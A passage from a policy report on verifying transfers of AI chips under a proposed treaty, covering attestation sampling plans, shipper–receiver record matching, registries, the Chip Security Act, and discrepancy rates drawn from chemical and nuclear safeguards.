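| Substituted chips (D) | Tests for 95% detection | Tests for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,095 | 1,141 |
| 8 (one server) | 359 | 503 |
| 17 (just over the MIRI draft's limit, for H100s) | 185 | 272 |
| 72 (one rack) | 46 | 70 |

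To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single substituted chip, the receiver must test 95 percent of the shipment. If a thief replaces a whole rack, the receiver needs only 46 tests for the same chance of finding at least one substitute.

The exact calculation gives the same eight numbers as the approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compared the IAEA's own approximation with the exact method and found that the exact method needs either the same number of samples or up to three fewer. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that some approximations in use make the sample too small, so a treaty might as well specify the exact calculation, which any laptop can do.

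### What should D be?

The choice of D affects the number of tests far more than the choice of formula does. According to Krieger and Burr, the IAEA sets D at the number of falsified items that would add up to a significant quantity, the amount whose loss the system must be able to detect. No treaty has set such an amount for chips. One candidate is the MIRI draft's limit for an undeclared cluster, 16 H100s, which gives the 185 tests in the table.

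The receiver has to test more chips with each faster generation of hardware unless negotiators raise the limit. If each chip had the power of four H100s, five would exceed the limit, and the receiver would need 519 tests for the same 95 percent.

The receiver should sample each chip model in a mixed shipment separately. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, note that the IAEA's plans assume that all the items in a group contain the same mass of nuclear material. The equivalent assumption for chips is that they all have the same computing performance. That assumption fails if half a consignment is new and half is two generations old, and a thief will replace the new chips.

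Section 74.55 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires American nuclear plants to use a sampling plan with at least a 99 percent chance of detecting missing items that total five "formula kilograms" or more across the plant. (Five formula kilograms is 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium.) The plant has 30 days to detect the loss of the most portable weapons-usable material from a vault, and three working days in less isolated parts of the secure area. Section 74.53 requires only a 95 percent chance of detecting losses from material in process.

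Moving from 95 to 99 percent adds 24 tests when the receiver is looking for a missing rack, and 144 when it is looking for eight missing chips. The extra testing seems manageable, but the comparison with section 74.55 is loose. That rule covers items already in storage, not deliveries, and it applies only if the plant has measured the items, somebody has independently confirmed the measurement, and the items are sealed or in a protected place. The plant then checks that each sampled item is present and intact. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a regular check of declared chips in a data centre.

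The rule does suggest a way to save work, though. An inspector could attest the chips at the shipping site and seal the crates. The receiver would then check every seal but test fewer chips. The number to test depends on how much the inspector trusts the seals.

### Why racks change the calculation

The formula assumes the receiver can pick out any chip and test it separately. This is realistic for chips on individual cards, but the example's chips arrive in 16 racks of 72. A random sample of 46 chips would include chips from about 15 of the 16 racks, so the receiver would have to switch on nearly every rack. If the same 1,152 chips came in servers of eight, the sample of 359 would include chips from about 137 of the 144 servers.

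If a thief had replaced one rack with a dummy, 46 tests spread over the whole shipment would have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A receiver who tried to save effort by powering up only four racks and testing all 288 chips in them would have a 25 percent chance.

Once a rack is on, the receiver needs only additional software requests to attest the other chips in it. It therefore makes sense to test every chip in racks and servers when the equipment first starts up. Sampling is useful for loose cards, spare parts and consignments that will sit in a warehouse for months.

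### Benches, time and cost

Since a chip needs power to attest, a receiving site must have either test benches or racks that it has already installed.

A bench for testing H100s needs a suitable host server as well as a power supply. The procedure that Gu and colleagues traced is part of confidential computing, a mode in which the chip works with a protected virtual machine on the server. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), this requires an AMD or Intel main processor with the right security features, and compatible software to run the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but their set-up could then connect only one of them at a time to a protected virtual machine.

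As an invented example, suppose mounting, starting and testing one card takes 15 minutes on one bench, and a technician costs $100 an hour.

| Tests per shipment | Bench hours | Benches needed for one shipment every 8-hour day | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 11.5 | 2 | $1,150 |
| 359 | 90 | 12 | $9,000 |
| 1,095 | 274 | 35 | $27,400 |

Labour for even the largest sample would cost less than one H100, which is worth about $31,000 at the MIRI draft's 2025 price, so cost is a weak reason not to test almost every chip. Providing 35 benches and the people to run them is a greater inconvenience, and handling each card twice creates some risk of damage.

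Testing chips in installed racks takes little extra equipment. Nvidia offers a free service, Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each server collects attestation evidence and sends it to Nvidia for checking, daily or on demand. The service's attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a site with both older and newer chips would need two procedures.

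The bigger drawback of waiting for installation is delay. A rack might sit in a holding area for weeks before the power and cooling are ready, and its chips would remain unverified until then. The receiver could confirm the delivery in two stages, scanning every label within a day or so of arrival and running attestation when the rack starts up. A treaty would need a deadline for the second stage, because otherwise a site could keep a dummy rack "awaiting installation" indefinitely.

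### Chips that arrive dead

Some chips will not respond to the test, and the receiver cannot tell whether such a chip has failed or is fake, since neither can sign a report. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who controls the host machine can disable the protected system at will, so an insider who does not want a chip tested can make it look broken.

A genuine, working chip can also fail attestation. Nvidia permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some Hopper GPUs so that customers do not have to return them. This changes the measurements that attestation checks, and with certain driver versions they no longer match the reference values. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability. The chip's signature can still be valid, so the receiver can identify the chip even when its measurements do not match. The receiver should record the signature and measurement results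 separately.

The receiver should record a chip that doesn't respond at all as delivered but unidentified. If one chip in 200 arrived dead (an invented rate), the shipments in the example would include about six each, or 1,440 a year, enough to fill 20 racks. Recording them all as received would make it easy for a thief to hide substitutions, and rejecting a whole shipment over about six dead chips would be excessive. The receiver should retest them on another bench in case the first was at fault, and send those that still fail to the manufacturer, which may be able to identify them from the silicon.

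The sampling plan must also allow for dead chips. At the same invented rate, about one in five samples of 46 chips would contain one. The receiver must count a dead chip as a possible substitute until someone identifies it. If staff could discard it and draw another, the thief could avoid detection by making his fakes look broken.

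## How would the two sets of records be matched, and who would keep them?

The custodian, whoever keeps the accounts, would compare signed lists from the shipper and the receiver chip by chip. Any chip that appeared on only one list would be listed as unresolved in the accounts until somebody explained the discrepancy. None of the AI proposals described so far spells out how to do this. The procedure below combines American nuclear rules with the MIRI draft, and the deadlines without a source are illustrative.

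### From notice to closing entry

1. At least 14 days ahead, as in the MIRI draft, the shipper tells the custodian how many chips it will send, which model they are and where they are going. The custodian gives the transfer a number, which every later record carries.
2. On loading day, the shipper scans every chip and digitally signs a shipping list. The list pairs each serial number with the chip's public identity key and gives the numbers of the seals on the crates.
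3. The custodian checks that every chip on the list is in the shipper's inventory. A chip that isn't there should not leave until somebody explains why.
4. When the truck leaves, the custodian moves the chips from the shipper's inventory to the transit account and sets a due date.
5. On arrival, the receiver checks the seals and signs for the crates. Responsibility for the crates passes at that signature.
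6. Within two working days, the receiver's staff scan every chip without having seen the shipper's serial numbers, and sign and file their own list. They add the results of attestation, in which a chip proves its identity, as the racks start up.
7. The custodian's software compares the two lists. Chips that match move from the transit account to the receiver's inventory, and the others stay behind with a code for the type of discrepancy.
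8. The custodian closes the transfer when every line either matches or has a signed explanation.

Every declared chip is then in exactly one account at any moment:

declared chips = chips in site inventories + chips in the transit account

A theft on the road leaves this total unchanged, and the stolen chips stay in the transit account as an entry that gets older every day. The uranium plant in the earlier example booked the full 100 kg and then subtracted 5 kg, but a chip receiver can book only the chips that match, because the others are still in the transit account under their own serial numbers. A chip that nobody ever finds should move to a permanent list of lost chips rather than out of the accounts.

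### Types of discrepancy

- Missing: the chip is on the shipping list but not on the receiver's list, and the due date has passed.
- Late: the whole consignment is overdue, but the carrier can say where it is. The custodian sets one new due date, after which the chips count as missing.
- Split: some of the chips came on one truck and the rest are coming on another. Both deliveries carry the same transfer number, and the rest keep their original due date.
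- Extra: the receiver found a chip that is not on the shipping list. The custodian looks it up. It may belong to another open transfer, which suggests a misrouted crate, or to another site's inventory. If it has no entry anywhere, somebody has been holding an undeclared chip.
- Duplicate: one serial number turns up on two chips, or in two sites' inventories. At least one of the entries is wrong.
- Serial number and key disagree: the label is on the list, but the chip answers with a different chip's key. Somebody has swapped the label or the chip, or the register paired them wrongly in the first place.
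- Unable to attest: the label is on the list, but the chip doesn't answer. It may be broken or fake.

A simple count hides some of these, because

chips sent − chips received = missing − extra − duplicates

### The example shipment, line by line

The receiver in the running example counted 1,140 chips out of 1,152. Suppose that each of the 16 racks has 18 trays of four chips, and that the comparison gives these invented results:

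| Result | Chips | What the enquiry finds |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and key both match | 1,130 | No enquiry needed |
| Serial number matches, but the chip doesn't answer | 6 | Waiting for the manufacturer to identify them |
| Serial number matches, but the key belongs to another chip | 1 | The register places that other chip at a third site |
| Second chip with the same serial number | 1 | Wrong sticker: its key belongs to one of the missing chips |
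| Not on the shipping list | 2 | The shipper replaced a faulty two-chip board and didn't update the list |
| On the shipping list but not found | 15 | 8 were on the next truck, 2 never left the shipper, 1 had the wrong sticker, 4 have no explanation |

The first five rows add up to the 1,140 chips that arrived. Fifteen of the listed serial numbers were missing, but the count was only 12 short because it included the two unlisted chips and the chip with the repeated sticker (15 − 2 − 1 = 12).

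After the enquiry, the custodian can account for 1,139 of the listed chips at the receiver and two at the shipper. The other eleven lines stay open. Four are for the missing chips, which made up one tray, six are for the silent chips, and one is for the chip with the wrong key. Counting would not have revealed the wrong key, because a chip arrived with the expected label. The chip that the shipper listed under that label is also missing, and the custodian has to ask the third site why one of its chips is somewhere else.

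### Deadlines and corrections

American nuclear plants have ten days to report a receipt. When the NRC proposed adding this deadline to its rules, an industry commenter asked for ten business days instead. The NRC refused because holiday closures could cause delays (Federal Register, 2008).

Even ten calendar days would be too slow for chips, because the chips in a stolen shipment could do enough training to reach the MIRI draft's limit in about that time. Slow receivers also leave more chips in the transit account. If delivery takes five days and the receiver takes ten more to send its list, the operator in the example would have about 11,800 chips in transit on an average day, compared with about 5,500 if the receiver takes two.

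The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a plant to report a loss or theft within one hour of discovering it, and to resolve any discrepancy the NRC finds in its reports within 30 days. The one-hour rule does not cover ordinary inventory differences, presumably because most of them are measurement error. A chip treaty would also need a short deadline for chips known to be missing and a longer one for entries that don't match, since many of those will be clerical mistakes.

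The accounts need a way to correct mistakes that doesn't let a thief alter old entries. The simplest rule is never to delete an entry. In the example, the shipper would file a correction that lists the two serial numbers to remove, the two to add, the reason and the person responsible, and the custodian would keep both versions. Each new entry can also include a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

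A shipper that could amend its list after seeing the receiver's could remove the four missing chips and blame a typing error. The custodian should therefore ask the shipper to confirm its list before telling it which lines failed to match. It should also check any correction that would eliminate a shortfall. If the shipper says two of the missing chips are still on its shelf, for example, an inspector can go there and attest them.

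Under the general American rule for nuclear material, a plant must keep its record of a receipt for as long as it has the material and for three years afterwards. The sender must keep its record of the transfer until its licence ends. A chip treaty could reasonably require both the shipper and the receiver to keep their records until some time after the chip is destroyed.

### Chips that go back for repair

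Returning a failed chip to its manufacturer is another transfer, with the data centre as shipper and the manufacturer as receiver. It needs the same notice, lists and due date. A dead chip cannot attest before it leaves, so the shipping list can give only its label and the key recorded for it in the register. The manufacturer's workshop then has to identify the chip it receives.

The chip that comes back from repair may not be the one that was sent. If the manufacturer sends a replacement, the custodian has to close the old chip's entry, with evidence that the chip was destroyed, and open a new one. If the workshop replaces one chip on a board that keeps its serial number, the serial number will match the record but the new chip's key will not. The comparison will flag this as a swap unless the workshop has reported the new pairing of serial number and key.

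An operator could also explain a missing chip by claiming it is out for repair. At the invented failure rate of one chip in 200, the example's operator would send back 1,440 chips a year. If each were away for 60 days, about 237 would be in repair on an average day, more than three racks' worth. The custodian can limit how long a false claim can hide a missing chip by setting a due date for each chip and requiring the workshop to file its own list of the chips it received.

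### The manufacturer as custodian

Nvidia already keeps some of the records that a custodian would need. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence program (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The program covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can use it to verify the chips' identity and location during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are.

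The manufacturer could also keep the records, since it has the first record of every chip it makes. But it can vouch only for its own chips, and it earns money from the customers it would have to report. It would also be checking its own deliveries, and rival states may not want it to hold their lists. Both objections also apply to relying on Nvidia for attestation.

### National registries

The United States has had a national registry of nuclear material since 1965, a database called the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, which the Department of Energy maintains. For any transfer of a gram or more within the country, shipper and receiver each complete their own part of a transaction report. The database uses these reports to calculate how much material each plant should have, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the result with what the plant reports. The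 NRC calls this reconciliation, and it is complete only when the plant has resolved every difference.

Many plants already did this routinely, but no regulation required it until 2009. In 2001 auditors found that the Department of Energy could not fully account for nuclear material it had lent or leased to licensees. A second audit, in 2003, raised doubts about the database. The NRC then asked every account holder for its inventory and sent staff to check some of the answers against the material on site. It found that licensees had gone years or decades without updating their entries, because the amounts they held or moved were below the reporting thresholds.

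The 2008 rule lowered the threshold for annual reports from 350 grams to one gram, which brought in about 200 more licensees. It also extended inventory reports to "holding accounts," where a few licensees kept material they weren't using, and made reconciliation compulsory. One commenter objected that rounding errors might make complete reconciliation impractical, but the NRC did not change the text.

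Thresholds are a problem for chip records, although rounding is not. The MIRI draft applies mainly to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, so a register that listed only those clusters would lose track of chips whenever an owner split one up. *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance* points out that removing chips from a register later is easy, while tracing and adding them is much harder. This is a good reason to register every chip at manufacture, whoever buys it. Warehouses of spare chips would also need accounts, as the obvious equivalent of the holding accounts.

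A national registry's main limitation is that it covers only one end of an international transfer. American importers of nuclear material fill in both the supplier's and the receiver's part of the report, after testing the material themselves. Exporters fill in only their own part unless there is a significant difference. Before the 2008 rule, exporters filled in both parts, but the NRC decided that the information on the foreign plant did not improve accuracy, and dropping it eliminated about 1,700 reports a year. The database therefore has no independent foreign record of imports or exports.

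The same limitation would apply to an American chip registry. Convergence Analysis, a research group that proposed one before the 2024 election, expected registering new chips to be simple, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, but expected reporting on sales between two foreign companies to be much harder. Such reporting would require the United States to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad, and the group thought allies would object. The group also warned that BIS was severely short of money.

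### An international body

An international body could receive the lists from both ends of a cross-border transfer, much as the IAEA receives reports from both states when nuclear material moves between them. It would also cover every manufacturer's chips. But it would have to be built from scratch, and governments would worry about putting every member's inventory in one place.

The most practical arrangement is probably for manufacturers to supply the pairing of labels and keys, national registries to match domestic transfers, and the international body to match transfers between states. This arrangement is weakest against a government that wants to divert chips itself, because that government controls the registry that would report the loss. The international body would therefore need to recheck a random sample of domestic transfers and have its own inspectors attest the chips.

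### What American law would require

The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. The bill is aimed at smuggling, mainly to China, and is not connected to a treaty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

In June 2026 the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It gives the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The mechanism can be any of several things:

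- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by an American or other approved company that all the chips are accounted for, if an American company also controls their operation, repair and disposal;
- location checks that use signals between the chip and a trusted server.

None of these compares what a shipper sent with what a receiver found. The text allows the Secretary to keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. This record would be close to a register, but keeping it is optional, and it would not include chips inside the United States. The Secretary could also waive the requirements for reasons such as an undue burden on American competitiveness.

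Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman claims no legal expertise and was discussing the committee's March text, but the record is still optional in the June version.

The proposed reporting duties have become weaker since 2025. The Senate bill introduced that May gave the Secretary 180 days to require licence holders to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, allowed a year for a rule that "includes" a duty to report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" such a duty.

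The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Its Fleet Intelligence announcement of 30 November 2026 suggests that at least part of the tracking is feasible.

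By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the bill needed from a lawmaker to be included in the final defence bill. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century. With a one-year deadline, the first requirements might not arrive until the end of 2027.

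### What the records reveal

The transfer records would be valuable to competitors, foreign militaries and thieves. In the example, the operator's rivals could learn how fast it is expanding, which chip models it buys and, from the repair returns, how often they fail. A foreign military could see where computing power is building up and whether a government site has suddenly started to receive chips. Thieves could learn from the advance notices when $36 million worth of chips will be on the road.

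Supporters and opponents of the Chip Security Act already disagree about privacy. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says location checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region, and that chip companies already collect more intrusive data. DQIndia's opinion piece *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a government mandate would raise doubts about the privacy and reliability of American technology. The Fund's reassurance does not apply to a treaty register, which would need each chip's identity, owner and exact site.

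The shipper and receiver could hide the serial numbers by filing hashes of them. The same number always gives the same hash, so the custodian could still compare the lists. Hashing alone is weak protection because serial numbers are short. If they have 13 digits, there are at most 10 trillion possibilities, and a graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes a second could try them all in about 17 minutes.

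Mixing a secret key into the hash stops this guessing. But if each pair of sites has its own key, the custodian cannot recognise a chip that appears in two pairs' lists. Another option is to hash the chip's public identity key, which is too long and random to guess. The custodian could then find duplicates across all sites. However, the manufacturer can keep a list of its chips' public keys, so it could work out which of its chips are in the register if it got a copy.

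Private set intersection is a method that lets two parties find which entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one standard version, state A converts each chip's identity into a number h in a suitable mathematical group and raises it to a secret power a. State B does the same with its own chips and a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own power. Because

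(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

a chip on both lists produces the same final number on both sides. Neither state can work backwards to the other's remaining chips, though each learns how long the other's list is. For the 288,000 chips in the example, the calculation should take an ordinary server a few minutes at most.

This method has little use within a single transfer, because both ends already know which chips they handled. It would be more useful between registries, where two states could confirm that no chip is in both inventories, or one could search the other's register for stolen chips. The search would work only if the other state had entered its chips honestly, because the method keeps the lists private but does not ensure they are complete.

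When an entry fails to match, the shipper and receiver would have to reveal its serial number to the custodian, but they could keep the other thousand or so hidden. The custodian would still see the pattern of deliveries. If 1,152 unreadable entries moved to the same site every working day, the custodian would know where chips were accumulating, which is probably what a military planner most wants to know. The treaty body needs the delivery totals to do its job, so protecting them would depend on rules about who may see them.

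## How often do records disagree where senders and receivers are already compared?

Governments and international bodies already compare senders' and receivers' records for some goods, and the records often disagree for innocent reasons. Inspectors under a chip treaty would need to know how often this happens. Otherwise, they could spend their time on typing errors or dismiss a theft as an ordinary mistake.

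No treaty register of chips exists, so evidence on how often records disagree has to come from customs statistics, chemical weapons controls and nuclear safeguards. The rates vary widely. About 70 percent of the larger yearly flows of controlled industrial chemicals show a discrepancy. States report transfers of the most dangerous chemicals one at a time, and one side's report is missing for only about 5 percent of those transfers.

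### Servers from Malaysia to China

Customs offices record a cross-border sale twice, as one country's export and the other's import. These paired records are called mirror statistics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, compared them for servers. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, more than six times the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

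Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. American rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so a dealer shipping servers from Malaysia to China has a reason to declare a false destination on export. The buyer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because the restrictions are American.

Epoch AI treats the gap as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it, which seems right, because ordinary trade can also produce a gap. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by the last destination the exporter knew of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to Shanghai, China's statistics show an import from Malaysia and Malaysia's show an export to Singapore. Enough of these sales would explain the whole gap. The two customs offices might also classify the same machine under different codes. Freight and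 insurance, which import values normally include, explain little of the gap, since they would add a few percent to the price of a server, not 500 percent.

Dollar values are also a poor way to count chips. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 for an H100, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 of them. But many servers contain no AI chips, so the number of restricted chips behind the gap could be close to 100,000 or close to zero. Known and alleged diversions don't establish the number either. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, while American prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion.

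Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. This comparison counts chips, which makes it better evidence than one based on dollar figures. But without serial numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the other chips are in a warehouse, in a data centre somewhere else or in China.

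### Yearly totals for controlled chemicals

The best published figures come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin and their closest ingredients. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses, and companies trade Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. For 2023, states declared transfers of about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals and 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals.

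After the end of each year, every member state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to, and imported from, each other country. OPCW staff then compare the exporter's total with the importer's. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) counts a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds a fixed amount:

- 1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ;
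- 100 kg for the other chemicals in part A of Schedule 2;
- 1 tonne for those in part B of Schedule 2;
- 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

A transfer also counts as a discrepancy if the exporter declares an amount above the limit and the importer declares nothing, according to *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Stimson Center collected the 2019 figures, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from the OPCW's annual reports (2024, 2025).

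| Year of trade | Declared transfers | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share of those above the threshold | States involved in discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

According to the Stimson Center, the rates in earlier years were similar.

Because states declare yearly totals, a "transfer" in these figures must be a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, which can include many shipments. The figures therefore do not mean that 70 percent of deliveries go wrong, since a single bad entry can make a yearly total disagree. Suppose a company ships twice a month and each shipment has a 5 percent chance of a clerical error large enough to exceed the limit. The chance of at least one such error in the year's 24 shipments is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71 percent.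 Yearly totals could thus disagree as often as the OPCW's do even if 95 percent of individual shipments were recorded correctly. The OPCW's figures can't confirm this explanation because they contain no data on single shipments.

### Why the totals disagree

The OPCW's guidance, written to help governments find the causes of their discrepancies, lists drafting errors among the most frequent. Officials mistype a number, enter litres as kilograms or confuse kilograms with tonnes. They also read punctuation differently, so "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. The guidance gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from units and how much from dates.

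Officials also sometimes declare the wrong chemical. In the guidance's example, state A declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to state B, which declares importing only 20. The 35-tonne difference exceeds the limit, so the OPCW writes to both states. State A then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical, which reduces the difference to 15 tonnes. Because this is below the limit, the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy, and neither state has to explain the remaining 15 tonnes.

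The same mistake had caused a difference in the second chemical, where state A's records showed 11 tonnes and state B declared 32. The OPCW did not report this difference because state A had declared its 11 tonnes only as "less than 30", as the rules allow, so there was no exact figure to compare.

Two governments' declarations can differ even when both are correct. States need not declare mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a chemical from part B of Schedule 2, but they may set a lower threshold. In the OPCW's example, an exporting state with a 10 percent threshold declares 25.8 tonnes, and an importing state with a 30 percent threshold declares 21 tonnes. The 4.8-tonne difference is a discrepancy, although neither state has to correct anything.

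Two states that use the same threshold can also disagree if they apply it to each company instead of to the national total. In another of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state 2.6, because the totals leave out small traders' sales.

Product names cause similar trouble. Some mixtures have their own registry number. If an exporter declares 58 tonnes of such a mixture and the importer declares 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes of its two ingredients, the totals match but the OPCW's comparison shows three discrepancies. Chip records could disagree in the same way if one site listed a rack and the other listed the 72 chips inside it.

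The totals follow the calendar year, so if a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter counts it in one year and the importer in the next, which can cause a discrepancy in both years. When trade is steady, these effects mostly cancel out. The operator in the chip example has about 3,900 chips in transit at the start of the year and about 3,900 at the end, so the yearly totals would agree. If its traffic doubled over the year, the totals would differ by about 3,900 chips even if none were missing.

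A shipment's route can also cause errors. An exporter may name a country that the goods only passed through, or the chemicals may enter a free port whose government may not know about the delivery and so declares nothing.

Some states declare late or not at all. Of the 102 states that submitted declarations of their past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. The OPCW cannot compare an export with an import that the receiving state has not yet declared.

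### What the OPCW has tried

In 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines on how to declare imports and exports. The WTO describes such guidance as a way to harmonise states' reports and so reduce discrepancies. The OPCW released a new electronic declaration system in 2020. In 2022 it added advice on resolving discrepancies to its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), mainly to protect confidential information. National officials discussed best practices for resolving discrepancies and the role of customs at a meeting in The Hague in November 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

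When totals disagree, the OPCW sends a letter, and the government replies on a form, choosing a cause from a list and giving a new figure if necessary. For errors such as a wrong unit, the completed form also serves as permission to amend the original declaration, so the government doesn't have to file a new one. Officials who email the form must not name the other country in the message, and refer to the discrepancy by a code instead. A chip treaty could use its transfer numbers as these codes.

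A government that has checked its data and found no error can reply "not identified". If both governments do this, they would have to check the individual shipments, which the yearly totals do not list. States have until 90 days after the end of the year to declare their trade, so by then it may be more than a year old, which would be far too late for chips.

The remedies do not seem to have prevented many discrepancies, since the rate was 71 percent for 2019 and 70 percent for 2023. They may have worked better at resolving discrepancies afterwards, but the OPCW's reports do not give the number resolved. The annual counts appear to use the declarations as first submitted, so later corrections would not reduce the rate.

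### Chemicals reported one transfer at a time

Schedule 1 chemicals have a stricter system, in which states notify the OPCW of individual transfers and then declare them again in their annual reports. American companies generally have to give their government at least 45 days' notice of a transfer, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

States declared 10 of these transfers for 2022 and 29 for 2023. The sending and receiving states had both notified and declared all but one each year, so 2 of the 39 transfers, or about 5 percent, lacked a report from one side.

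This is the closest published analogue to what the MIRI draft proposes for chips, with its 14 days' notice of each transfer. But the sample is small, and with two failures in 39, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1 percent to about 17 percent. The figure also covers only whether both states reported the transfer, not whether they reported the same quantity. And these are a few carefully watched deliveries a year, whereas the operator in the chip example makes 250.

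In both failures, the receiving state reported the transfer and the sending state did not. In chip accounts, such transfers would show up as extra chips, so a system that searched only for shortfalls would have overlooked both.

If 5 percent of the example operator's shipments had a mismatch, the custodian would have about 13 to resolve each year. At the 70 percent rate for yearly chemical totals, it would have 175. These numbers aren't forecasts, but they show how much the workload depends on the design of the reports.

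### Nuclear shipments between states

The IAEA also matches one state's exports with another's imports, a process it calls "transit matching" and describes in its guide to reporting (IAEA, 2016). It does not appear to publish how many transfers fail to match, so its rate can't be compared with the OPCW's.

IAEA reporting rules prevent some of the mismatches that chemical traders run into. The receiving plant records the shipper's value, so the two reports can match even when the two plants' scales disagree. Both states also use the same batch name, so IAEA staff can match reports by more than weight.

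Timing still causes temporary mismatches. If a drum leaves one country in late March and reaches another in early April, the two reports are due a month apart, and in between the IAEA could have a record of the shipment but not of the receipt, although nobody has made a mistake. Chip accounts would have the same problem over shorter periods, and the transit account's due dates are meant to deal with it.

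### Which mismatches would serial numbers remove?

A list of serial numbers would remove several of the causes of discrepancies that the OPCW identifies. It has no units or decimal marks, and if it gives dates for each chip, a transfer sent in one year and received in the next would not cause a mismatch. Other causes would remain unless the treaty also set common rules on what to list.

| Cause of mismatch | Would chip serial numbers remove it? |
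|---|---|
| Wrong units, decimal marks or typing errors | Mostly, if staff scan the numbers instead of typing them |
| Wrong product declared | Yes, if the register gives the model for each number |
| Shipment in December, arrival in January | Yes, because the custodian follows each chip until it arrives |
| Mixture declared as its ingredients, or a rack as its chips | Only if both ends list individual chips |
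| Different national thresholds | Only if states must declare every chip, including those in small clusters |
| Goods passing through a third country or a free port | Partly, because the chip can be recognised when a declared site next records it |
| No declaration, or a late one | No |

The causes in the top half of the table are clerical, and the OPCW's descriptions suggest they are common. A chip register should therefore do much better than 70 percent, but nobody can say how much better until one has run for a while. A pilot covering a few months of ordinary deliveries between two willing companies would give a more useful rate than any of the figures above.

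The causes in the bottom half matter more for security because a diverter can imitate them. A dealer diverting chips could route them through a free port, or split them among buyers too small to declare anything. The receiver's list would then be missing or incomplete for what looked like an ordinary reason. Serial numbers would help only if one of the chips later reached a site that files a list.

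## Which discrepancies should be investigated, and how far?

Every chip that appears in only the shipper's or only the receiver's records deserves at least a quick check, because a complete count has no measurement error to allow for. Clerical mistakes and dead chips will still cause mismatches, but accepting a set number of mismatches unchecked would not separate these from thefts.

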